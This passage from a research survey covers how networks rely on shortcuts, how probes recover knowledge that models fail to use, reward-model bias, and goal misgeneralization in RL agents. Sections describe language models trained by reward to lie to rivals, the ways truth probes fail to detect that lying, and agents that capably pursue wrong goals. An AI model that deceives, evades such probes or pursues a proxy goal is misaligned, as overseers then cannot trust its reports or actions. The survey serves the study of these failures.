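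For reworded instructions, the targeted method trained 3.1 million parameters, or 0.04% of the model, and came within one success of full tuning. An evenly spread LoRA of about the same size had only 7 successes out of 30, so where the changes were made mattered a great deal. Full tuning did well in the scene it had trained on and much worse in the new one, which fits the account of forgetting. However, Syed and colleagues trained every method for ten passes through the data, and full tuning might have done better if stopped earlier. The targeted method beat the strongest rival version of LoRA by two to six successes in the new scenes, too few for any single comparison to be statistically significant.

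The last row of the table is a negative result, since no way of distributing the changes was clearly better than another. The physical obstruction hid part of the target, whereas the simulated clutter had left it visible. With the obstruction, the predicted need for change was spread over the middle and late layers of the vision encoder instead of concentrated in the action head. Two shifts labeled "spatial" can therefore need changes in different regions, so the name of a shift is a poor guide to which layers must change.

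When Syed and colleagues applied all the simulated changes at once, the largest model's success rate was 56.1% when the whole budget went to the leading region, 62.4% when it was spread evenly, and 73.4% with their graded allocation. A single block is enough only when the shift affects a single part of the computation. None of these shifts was built around a shortcut, so the study supports a general link between shifts and layers but does not test it for spurious features.

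### Language models

Most research on layer selection in language models is about teaching a new skill without losing old ones. Pang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Adapt Matters*, trained four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on math problems, using LoRA either in every layer or only in selected ones. They selected layers whose output points in a clearly different direction from their input, because these layers tended to have the largest squared gradients on the new task. They measured forgetting with commonsense questions.

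| Model | Mathematics, all layers | Mathematics, selected layers | Commonsense, before training | Commonsense, all layers | Commonsense, selected layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 51.8% | 52.2% | 33.4% | 25.8% | 31.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.8% | 66.9% | 59.1% | 43.8% | 58.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 64.0% | 64.8% | 32.0% | 25.4% | 34.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 55.4% | 56.2% | 64.4% | 37.0% | 46.2% |

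Training only the selected layers gave about the same mathematics accuracy as training all of them, with a gain of at most 1.1 points, but the models kept much more of their commonsense accuracy. On the smallest model, training the same number of randomly chosen layers gave 51.4% accuracy in mathematics and 27.1% on commonsense questions. Different sets of layers can evidently learn the same task, so the success of one set is weak evidence of where the ability was, or whether the model had it before training.

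The commonsense scores are also an uncertain measure of forgetting. Training all layers of Llama-3-8B on programming raised its commonsense score from 32.0% to 61.7%. The model probably did not learn that much common sense from code, and may have just become better at answering in the expected format.

Researchers can also change a model's behavior without deciding where the relevant weights are. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) does so in a frontier language model with ordinary low-rank tuning on demonstrations.

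### Whether the layer that repairs a failure also caused it

In natural shifts nobody knows which layer causes the failure, so Lee and colleagues created failures whose location they knew. They added noise to the weights of one block of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, then tuned each part of the network in turn.

| Part tuned | Noise in first block | Noise in second block | Noise in third block | Noise in last layer |
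| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First block | 92.5% | 27.7% | 27.2% | 37.4% |
| Second block | 68.8% | 92.6% | 46.6% | 61.0% |
| Third block | 48.0% | 59.7% | 92.1% | 92.0% |
| Last layer | 33.7% | 34.8% | 62.0% | 91.8% |
| All | 87.8% | 91.9% | 92.0% | 91.3% |

Tuning the damaged part always restored the network. But when the last layer was damaged (right-hand column), tuning the third block worked just as well, because the block learned to produce a representation that suited the damaged layer. So even if tuning the last convolutional block repairs a classifier that relies on backgrounds, the cause may still be a last layer that gives the bird too little weight.

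Tuning only the last layer leaves the representation unchanged, so success shows that the original representation was already good enough. Tuning any lower block changes the representation, so success shows only that the new one is good enough. Lee and colleagues' results for Waterbirds and CelebA are therefore informative, although last-layer tuning beat full tuning by only a small margin.

A tuned block may also learn the task from the target data instead of reusing what the network learned in pretraining. *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) considers this possibility for networks that approximate physical simulations, and studies the shift by measuring how much of the network must change. With every pretrained weight frozen, small added modules, about 5% of the parameters, brought the error on new geometries to 0.0412, compared with 0.0387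 for full tuning. The paper attributes this to what the network learned in pretraining and not only to the capacity of the modules. However, modules inside the network can compute new combinations of features, so this is weaker evidence about the original representation than a refitted head would be.

When tuning the last layer fails to repair a network but tuning a lower block succeeds, the core feature may have been absent or lost in the later layers. Telling which requires probes on the frozen layers. The number of target examples also affects which block looks best, since tuning the whole network catches up as the data grows. A ranking of blocks measured on a few hundred images therefore reflects how much data each block needs to adapt as well as where the fault lies.

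## Language and vision-language models that hold information they do not use

A Waterbirds classifier has one known shortcut, and its small head takes a single vector per image as input. Large pretrained models differ in both respects. A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the same last layer scores every token in the vocabulary for every task. Information about the answer may also exist only in a middle layer, or only at one position in the text or image, and never reach the last layer's input. A badly weighted head is therefore only one possible reason for a probe to do better than the model's own answers.

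### Arrows in diagrams

Yoshida and colleagues looked for such a gap by asking vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in text, about eleven properties of simple diagrams. Each diagram had five labeled shapes (nodes) joined by arrows. Their main model, Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters, named a node's color correctly 95.5% of the time but gave an arrow's direction correctly only 53.9% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Three other models did no better than guessing on direction.

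They then fitted linear probes at every layer. Their pilot probes had relied on the shortcuts described earlier for all eleven properties, so the training set for the new probes also included diagrams without the target. The new probes could decode node properties and counts from the part of the model that processes the image. Their accuracy on arrow direction was near chance there, but they could decode it in the language model, at the words in the question that name the two nodes.

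The researchers conclude that the models hold information they fail to use, but the evidence for arrow direction is weaker than this suggests. They count a probe as successful if it beats guessing, and for each layer they report the image position with the highest accuracy. On 200 test images, a probe that found the arrow but guessed its direction would beat 50% at some position by chance. The rise in accuracy at the words naming the nodes is better evidence, because chance would not produce a rise at those words in particular. Still, an appendix describes arrow direction as "poorly captured" by linear probes.

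The study tested whether the model uses what the probes decode by replacing activations with an average activation, either at the positions where the probes succeeded or at the same number of random positions. Replacing the activations where the probes succeeded lowered accuracy on node shape by up to 55.7 points more than replacing random ones. Accuracy on arrow direction barely changed, but it was already near chance, so this result doesn't show whether the model uses that information. The intervention therefore confirms use only for properties the model could already report.

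Fine-tuning did change the answers. It used small low-rank corrections trained on 4,900 examples, first in the language model alone and then in both parts.

| Property | Guessing | Before tuning | Language model tuned | Both parts tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Color of a node | 12.5% | 95.5% | 99.0% | 93.5% |
| Number of arrows leaving a node | 20.0% | 40.6% | 66.0% | 68.3% |
| Direction of an arrow | 50.0% | 53.9% | 70.8% | 72.7% |
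| Existence of a two-arrow path | 50.0% | 55.9% | 59.1% | 68.0% |

Because the image part was frozen, the 17-point gain on direction must come from information already in its output. The probes' accuracy hardly changed after tuning, which the researchers take as a sign that the model learned to use existing signals. But the tuned layers could also have learned to work out direction from raw visual detail, just as a tuned lower block of an image classifier can compute something new. Performance on the two-arrow path improved much more when the image part could change too, so the failure there probably comes partly from the image features.

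Results differed slightly for flowcharts. Arrow direction was decodable in the image part and in the middle layers of the language model's text processing, but not in its final layers. The information seems to be lost before the output, so a new last layer would not recover it.

Object hallucination, in which a model mentions objects that are not in the picture, is closer to the Waterbirds problem because co-occurrence acts as the shortcut. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025) reports that probes detected whether an object was present with 94.92% accuracy, against 80.79% for the model's own answers. The paper traces the bias mainly to the output layer, which tended to favor objects that usually accompany what the image shows. The 14-point gap doesn't prove by itself that this layer is the main source, because a probe trained for one yes-or-no question has an advantage over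 a layer used for every task.

### Facts that a model can recognize but not produce

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, gave the idea of hidden knowledge a definition. For one question, take every pair of a correct and a plausible incorrect answer, and score each answer by some method:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

A model has hidden knowledge if a score computed from its activations gives a clearly higher average K than any score computed from its output probabilities.

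One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name "B58" with a BMW engine. The candidate answers for Gemma-2-9B were two correct ones ("Volvo Buses" and "Volvo") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Ranking answers by the model's probability of generating them put the correct answer first in three pairs, so K, the fraction of pairs ordered correctly, was 0.375. A linear probe ordered all eight correctly.

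The full study used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each question the researchers sampled 1,000 answers, added the correct one if it was missing, and had another language model grade them. The probe, trained on separate questions, beat the best output-based score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma. The best output-based score came from asking the model whether a given answer was true, so direct questioning recovered some of what the model failed to generate.

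For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose the final answer from the model's sampled answers, without altering the model's activations.

| How the answer was chosen | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| The model's ordinary answer | 21.2% |
| Most frequent of 1,000 samples | 22.0% |
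| Highest probability | 22.3% |
| Highest probe score | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, with the correct answer added if missing | 32.0% |

The probe scored 2.5 points higher than the ordinary answer, and choosing by probability alone scored 1.1 points higher. The 32.0% score is not achievable because it requires someone to supply the correct answer.

That condition also makes this result different from last-layer retraining. On Waterbirds, the probe and the original head take the same vector as input. Here the probe uses activations that the model computes after it has received a candidate answer, so a better last layer could not have used them to produce the answer. The study is good evidence that models recognize facts they fail to recall, but weak evidence that their output layer misweights a fact already present in its input.

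Probes can also produce answers that the model never computed. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), probes recovered the correct result of a sum when the model gave a wrong one. But probes could also decode the numbers being added with nearly perfect accuracy, so a probe might have learned to add them itself. The paper concludes that the evidence doesn't fully justify the claim that the model's activations contained the correct result.

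### Models trained to answer wrongly

In the studies described so far, it is not certain what the model had learned. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, reduced that uncertainty by deliberately creating a gap between the information a model holds and the answers it gives. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 sets of questions. The training answers were correct when the prompt contained the name Alice and followed a systematic error when it contained Bob. In one set, which asks whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, Bob's answer depended only on whether the second sentence contained a negation word, the same shortcut as in MultiNLI.

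The researchers trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. They measured AUROC, the same metric as the AUC used on the chest X-rays, where guessing scores 0.5. A probe trained to predict Bob's own answers reached 0.53, and a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts reached 0.87. The best transferred probe reached 0.79, which closed about 75% of the gap between those two scores. Without the change in difficulty, transfer closed 89% of the gap.

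The information was also present in the final layer, where a probe trained with the correct labels reached 0.862 on Bob's activations, against 0.867 in Alice's contexts. The model failed to use a feature it had, much as networks do on Waterbirds, though here the researchers had trained it to do so. It still had to give the correct answer in Alice's contexts, so training favored keeping that computation.

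The researchers got these results by decoding and did not use the probes to correct Bob's answers. In an appendix, they report that directions from a simpler probe, which takes the difference between the average activations on true and false examples, affected the model's output far more than directions from logistic regression. So the direction that decodes a property best is not always the best for changing behavior.

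Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to describe a secret word without stating it. The word appeared in neither the model's prompt nor its training data. Methods that read the model's activations recovered the word, but so did methods that used only its outputs.

### When a truth probe learns the wrong thing

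Mallen and colleagues noticed that probes on later layers sometimes followed Bob's false answers, and they identified a possible reason. In Alice's contexts, the correct answer and the model's answer are the same, so the training data does not reveal which one a probe has learned to predict. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) builds an experiment around this ambiguity.

The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe trained only on allies to predict the bit receives exactly the same labels as one trained to predict the answer the task prescribes. With rivals, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the bit, so the probe's two scores satisfy

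AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

An AUROC of 0.006 for predicting the truth is therefore an AUROC of 0.994 for predicting the prescribed answer. The table compares probes trained only on ally conversations with probes trained on both ally and rival conversations. All were tested on rival conversations at the final layer.

| Model | False answers to rivals | Trained on allies | Trained on both |
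| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B, trained by reward | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by reward | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed to deceive | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by reward, same answer to every rival | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |

The ally-only probe is like an image classifier trained without minority groups. Adding rivals helps the probe in the same way that balanced groups help a refitted head. It also shows that the truth is more than a by-product of the prescribed answer and the listener's role, because the truth is the XOR of those two, which no weighted sum of them can compute.

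The probe trained on both had about 700 examples instead of 350, so the labels were not the only difference in the comparison. The bit also appears in the prompt, so the probe may read a retained copy of the input. Jayabahu claims only that the information remains decodable, not that the model uses it. The experiment does show that a truth probe can fail completely while the truth remains decodable.

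Refitting a probe for each condition can also mislead. Under one version of the instructions to Llama-3.1-8B, a newly fitted probe and one carried over from a reference version both classified allies perfectly. On rivals, the new probe had an AUROC of 0.080, while the carried-over probe had 0.986.

Such failures also occur outside artificial games. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama-3.3-70B scored above 0.95 on the kind of truthfulness they were trained on. One trained on a kind of lying the paper calls expectation-inverted scored about 0.28 on five other kinds. Probes trained on all the kinds together did well on each. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes for correct answers often failed on tasks very different from those they were trained on, and probes trained on separate tasks shared few features.

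*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports a more positive result. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better than probes trained on MMLU itself. Having varied, clean training examples may matter more than having examples similar to the test questions, but these results don't establish that.

### From decoding to a changed answer

If a probe can detect that a model is about to be wrong, changing the model's activations might correct the answer. Basu (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested four such methods on a task in which a model must recognize hazardous cases. Probes separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 98.2%, but the model itself caught 65 of the 144 hazards. One of the methods, steering, shifts the activations along a chosen direction. It corrected 19 of the 79 misses but disrupted 4 of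 the 65 correct detections, so the model then caught 80 hazards.

The reported gap of 53 percentage points between knowledge and output probably overstates the problem. It matches the difference between the probe's AUROC and the model's detection rate of 45%. AUROC measures how well a score ranks cases, whereas a detection rate also depends on the threshold for flagging a case. A model that ranked cases perfectly but flagged few of them would show a similar gap.

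*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) found a similar result for models that write code by gradually refining a whole passage. Linear probes could read information about correctness from all six models, but they did not consistently outperform the models' own confidence, and steering did not reliably help.

One reason may be that a direction's effect depends on the context in which researchers found it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a refusal feature that researchers found in chat-formatted text and that failed to carry over to ordinary web text. The same intervention can also affect several behaviors at once. A failed steering attempt therefore shows only that this change to the activations was not enough to make the model use the information, not that the model lacks it.

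### Editing the head of a reward model

Reward models come closest to the Waterbirds setting. Developers use them to train chat models towards responses that people prefer. Many have a linear head, as in *BiasReducer* (2026):

r = w · h + b

where h is the representation of a response, w the head's weights, b a constant and r the score. People's preferences often correlate with a response's length or with its agreement with the user, so a reward model can learn to score those attributes instead of quality.

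*One Bias After Another* (2026) removes such an attribute from h just before the head. It takes the difference between two average activations as the attribute's direction p, scaled to length 1, and subtracts the part of h along p. Removing the whole part is equivalent to editing the head:

w · (h − (p · h) p) = (w − (w · p) p) · h

Finding the bias direction p requires balanced examples, just as refitting a head does. In the two-feature classifier with weights (1, 2), removing the pure background direction (0, 1) leaves (1, 0), which classifies every group correctly. But if p comes from images in which background and bird match 95% of the time and both classes are equally common, the difference between the averages for the two backgrounds points along (0.9, 1), because water backgrounds mostly come with waterbirds. Removing that direction leaves weights of about (−0.44, 0.40), which misclassify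 all four groups.

*BiasReducer* edits w directly. It uses preference data to determine an edit for each of several attributes, then chooses which edits to apply for a new dataset without that dataset's preference labels. It therefore needs fewer labels than refitting the head on balanced data, but it has to infer from unlabeled responses whether an attribute is a shortcut in the new setting.

That inference is hard to make for length, because length is partly a shortcut and partly a sign of useful content. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work that tested two remedies: balancing the training data by length, and using a two-head model to separate length from the rest of the score. Both weakened the link between length and reward, but they also lowered overall agreement with human preferences and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people favored the longer response.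 The paper adds that reward models rely on several correlated shortcuts, so suppressing length may push the optimization towards flattery or a confident tone.

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, change the representation instead of editing the head. They assume that spurious and non-spurious hidden variables jointly generate the text, and prove that the non-spurious ones can be identified from data under their model. They then train the reward model on estimates of those variables. They report more robust reward models on both synthetic and real data. Changing the representation is necessary if every entry of h mixes length and quality in the same proportions, as in the linear model with a single hidden unit.

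## Wrong goal or missing ability in trained agents

Developers use reward models to train agents, which can also fail in two ways. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives an observation, such as an image of a game, and chooses an action. Training makes an action more likely if it tends to lead to reward. The network that chooses actions from observations is called the policy. A trained agent that does badly in a new situation may be unable to do the task there, or it may be able to do the task but do something else.

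### Two definitions of goal misgeneralization

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use "goal misgeneralization" for an agent that stays capable in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. They contrast it with a capability failure, in which the agent does nothing sensible. To separate the two formally, they compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes:

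p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)
p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

Here R ranges over possible reward functions, d ranges over policies that need not aim at anything ("devices"), and η is the prior probability of each. If p_agt is larger on average and the reward is low, the agent has misgeneralized its goal.

They tested the definition in a small grid world where any accessible square could be the goal. A smaller number in the two middle columns means the explanation fits better.

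| Behavior | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of "agent" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaches the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, policy goes to the old position | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, policy gets stuck | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The calculation needs a list of possible goals and quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. Langosco and colleagues therefore judged the agent's goal from its behavior in their video-game experiments.

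Under this definition, the policy that walks to the old position counts as goal-directed even if it has never learned to recognize the goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add a condition that excludes such a policy. They define goal misgeneralization as a failure in which the model is capable of the intended goal in the test setting, but its behavior there fits some other goal instead. If the model isn't capable of the intended goal, they call it a capability failure.

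They count a model as capable of a task if tuning it to do the task well is quicker than training a model on the task from scratch. Tuning could mean improving the prompt or doing a little fine-tuning. They call this definition provisional.

One of their examples shows both failures in the same agent. The agent has to visit colored spheres in an order it doesn't know at the start. During training, a bot that visited the spheres in the right order was sometimes present, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers replaced it with a bot that used a wrong order, the agent followed that bot too and scored far worse than a random policy, although it could observe its own negative rewards. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map.

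It is less clear that following the wrong bot meets the added condition. Shah, Varma and colleagues argue that the agent could in principle work out from its rewards that it was visiting the wrong spheres. But an agent trained with a helpful bot may have learned little about finding the order by trial and error. Fine-tuning this agent on a few episodes with a misleading bot and comparing it with one trained from scratch would help settle this.

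### The same distinction in features

The condition about capability is what makes the two failures of agents correspond to the two failures of classifiers.

| | Classifier | Agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Core feature encoded but outweighed | recognizes the bird, answers by the background | able to do the intended task, does another one |
| Core feature not encoded | cannot tell the birds apart | unable to do the intended task |

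Suppose an agent has learned to run to the right and has no usable information about the coin it should collect. It runs skilfully in the wrong direction, so Langosco and colleagues' definition would count it as goal misgeneralization. Shah, Varma and colleagues' definition would instead count it as lacking an ability, like a classifier whose representation doesn't carry the core feature.

The correspondence is exact in a toy example from the same paper. An assistant books flights for Alice by scoring each flight with a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. Alice's true weights are (−1, −5, −3), so she prefers cheap daytime flights without stops. In the two past choices that the assistant learned from, she took the non-stop flight, which also happened to fly at night. The assistant learned the weights (1, −5, 2), which explain those choices just as well.

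Now suppose Alice can choose between two non-stop flights, one by day at a cost of 4 and one at night at a cost of 8. Her weights give them scores of −4 and −11, while the learned weights give 4 and 10, so the assistant books the night flight, which she likes less. Changing three weights would correct this, but no change to those weights could make the assistant choose the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because that would require a feature it doesn't have. The two-feature classifier has the same structure, with a last layer in place of the reward function.

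Shah, Varma and colleagues also describe shortcuts in image classifiers as goal misgeneralization. In one example, a classifier learns to tell wolves from huskies on pictures in which only the wolves stood in snow. They list its intended goal as detecting wolves, its misgeneralized goal as detecting snow, and its capability as "image feature detection". That capability is too broad to meet their own condition that the network could quickly learn to recognize wolves without snow. Retraining only the last layer would test this more strictly than fine-tuning every layer, which might itself teach the network about wolves.

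### Coins and mazes

The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward of 10 when it reaches a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When they placed the coin elsewhere, the agents still went to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

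They then trained more agents on levels where some of the coins were placed at random. Randomly placing 2% of the coins was enough to make the agents collect the coin much more often in the test levels, and larger shares helped more. In Waterbirds, about 5% of the training images break the correlation, but standard training still leaves many errors on the minority groups. The variety of levels may explain some of the difference, since it makes the exceptions harder to memorize.

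Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and ten training runs. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later collected coins wherever they were placed.

Neither experiment shows whether the original agents had learned to recognize a coin. Both teams trained new agents on the varied levels, so every layer could change, as in group DRO. Langosco and colleagues also found that their original agent missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would, so the coin had some influence on its movements. Shah, Varma and colleagues found that their original agent earned almost the same reward whether the coin was visible or invisible. This is evidence about what the agent used, but it doesn't rule out a coin detector with almost no influence on the output, just as the shuffling test couldn't rule out a truck detector.

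In a second game, the agent is a mouse that must find cheese in a maze. Langosco and colleagues always put the cheese in the upper right corner during training, and the trained agent went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within a square region at the corner, up to 16 positions wide. Agents trained with wider regions were better at finding cheese anywhere, but they kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

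Agents can also learn proxies other than position. In another version, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 cases. Nothing in the training data indicated whether color or shape was the intended feature.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such choices on a larger scale. They trained 108 agents to reach objects with a particular color and shape in small mazes. Twelve agents trained on one kind of object, and 96 trained on one kind and then on another. The researchers then tested the agents in 276 environments, each a maze containing a different pair from a set of 24 objects, and counted how often each agent reached each object first over 100 attempts.

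Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, fitted to some of the pairs, and the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually influenced the choice more than color, unlike in the 2022 result, where agents preferred the yellow gem. So the 2022 result on color doesn't generalize, and which feature an agent follows depends on the particular objects, network and training.

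Agents trained on two objects in turn kept some preferences from the first stage, even for features the second object lacked. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued the shared feature more and the new one less than they would have otherwise. Brown and Young compare this with gradient starvation, in which a dominant feature suppresses the learning of others, much as confident reliance on a shortcut slows the learning of XOR. They measured the agents' choices, so an agent might still have encoded a feature it valued little.

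### Keys without chests

A proxy can also be a useful step towards the reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with keys and chests, where each chest requires one key and only opening chests brings a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When they tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them. Sometimes it tried to reach the key icons that showed its inventory in the corner of the screen.

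Keys differ from the background of a bird photo because the agent needs them. They were scarce during training, so a policy that valued them highly did well. The agent failed when keys were no longer scarce, though it was still good at finding them. Collecting a key also happens sooner and more often than opening a chest, which Langosco and colleagues suggest makes key collection easier to learn as a goal.

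### An actor and a critic with different proxies

Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with an actor-critic method. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. Training uses these estimates to judge the actor's choices.

To find out what the CoinRun critic had learned, the researchers compared its estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the wall at the end passable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the agent reached the wall, which is where the coin usually was during training. Yet the actor kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it got there.

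The critic's estimates tracked the wall, while the actor moved right regardless of it. Langosco and colleagues conclude that an actor could learn the wrong goal even if its critic had learned to value situations correctly. Neither part had been trained on the area beyond the wall, so the critic's estimates there may mean little. The critic also plays no part in choosing actions after training, so it could not have corrected the actor. Still, one agent can evidently contain two different proxies for the same reward, so its "goal" depends on which part a researcher examines.

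### Activations that track the cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for the intended goal inside the 3.5-million-parameter network of one of these maze agents. The agent had trained with the cheese anywhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the upper right corner.

The agent pursued the corner less consistently than the first maze experiment suggests. Mini and colleagues analyzed about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner separate, and the agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances, including the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese. The agent was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was close to the fork, even after the researchers controlled for route length.

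They then examined a layer about halfway through the network, with 128 feature maps of 16 by 16 activations. In 11 of the maps, the high activations followed the position of the cheese. To check that these maps affected behavior, they replaced the maps' activations with those from a different maze. The most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The maps therefore influence the agent mostly through the position of the cheese, but also have some other effect.

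The researchers could also redirect the agent by raising one of the layer's 32,768 activations to 5.5, at the spot corresponding to a chosen square. The agent often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The method worked less well for squares far from the route to the corner. Raising an activation in all 11 maps helped only slightly. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must also encode the cheese's position in other activations.

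This is good evidence that the agent had learned the core feature. The redirected agent sometimes ignored the marked square, just as the original agent sometimes ignored the cheese. In those cases the researchers had put the marker into the network, so the failure lay in how the later layers used it. Similarly, a classifier can detect the bird and still base its label on the background.

Encoding the cheese was useful during training because the cheese's position varied within the corner region, so going to the corner wasn't always enough. An agent trained with the cheese in one fixed square would have gained less from learning about it, like the Dominoes networks that had a perfect shortcut.

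Mini and colleagues also tried adding and subtracting whole patterns of activation. They recorded the difference between the activations with and without cheese in a maze. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar pattern for the corner made the agent more likely to go there, but subtracting it didn't make the agent less likely to. The only changes that worked therefore moved the agent further from the intended goal. The experiment shows that the activations influence behavior, but it does not repair the agent as deep feature reweighting repairs a classifier.

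### Checking a language model's moves against its own map

An agent that is pursuing its goal can still make a wrong move if it is mistaken about its surroundings. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish such mistakes from a lack of goal-directedness. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move one step at a time through 300 grids, each presented as text with walls and a goal square. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floors to mazes.

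To decode the model's map, they trained a probe to predict whether a given square is a wall, open floor, the goal or the agent. The probe receives the square's coordinates and activations from before the model starts its written reasoning. A probe with a hidden layer was right for about 70% of squares, and up to 75.7% on 11-by-11 grids. It placed the agent and the goal within two steps of their true positions on average, but it often missed walls.

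A linear probe reached only 39.1%, but the comparison with the larger probe can't support the researchers' inference that the model encodes the map nonlinearly. A linear probe that receives the activations and coordinates side by side can give each type of square only one convex patch of the grid, so it couldn't reproduce scattered walls even if the activations described them perfectly. The larger probe might also build part of the map itself.

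The researchers then worked out the best move at each step on the decoded map and compared it with the model's actual move.

| Grid size | Moves that are best on the true grid | Moves that are best on the decoded map | Wrong moves that are best on the decoded map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
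| 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 82.5% of the moves were best on the decoded map, and the map accounted for 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid. Arghal and colleagues conclude that an inaccurate map, more than a lack of goal-directedness, explains a substantial share of the failures, so this section counts those failures as missing ability.

That share is probably too high. On an open floor, about half of all moves bring an agent closer to a typical goal, so an unrelated map would also account for some wrong moves. The share fell to 37.4% in the densest mazes, where usually only one move is right. The true grid also predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did, so the probe missed information the model used. Allowing several possible positions for the agent and the goal raised agreement, but it also made more moves count as correct.

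The experiments gave little evidence that the model acts on the decoded map. Replacing activations in a single layer, at the positions between the prompt and the answer, had no effect. Replacing them changed the model's moves only when done in all layers at once, either at the words that describe the grid or just before the answer.

In the same study, the model showed a similar bias towards useless keys. When the grid held a key but no door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two routes to the goal were equally short, it chose the one with a useless key about two thirds of the time. The researchers suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. It reached the goal in 98.9% of the attempts without a door, so a distracting goal explains the detours better than a missing ability does.

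### Why more ability can make a wrong goal worse

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, distinguish the same two failures and argue that they need different remedies. They consider an agent that plans with two learned models: a transition model, which predicts what each action will lead to, and a reward model, which scores the predicted results. A better transition model makes the agent more competent, which would usually reduce failures of capability. But if the reward model is biased, the agent also becomes better at reaching the wrong results.

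Methods that usually help an agent in new situations, such as more training on how its environment works, may do harm if the agent has the wrong goal. Suppose an agent reaches the outcome it aims for with probability p, and this outcome is worth −1 to its designers while any other is worth 0. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the expected value from −0.5 to −0.9. If the outcome were worth 1 instead, the same improvement would raise the expected value from 0.5 to 0.9.

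The agent that followed the misleading bot illustrates the argument, because its navigation skill earned it large negative rewards, while an agent that stood still or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. Image classifiers offer a weaker analogy. In the Waterbirds networks that Izmailov and colleagues compared, better features often didn't correct the weights in the original head.

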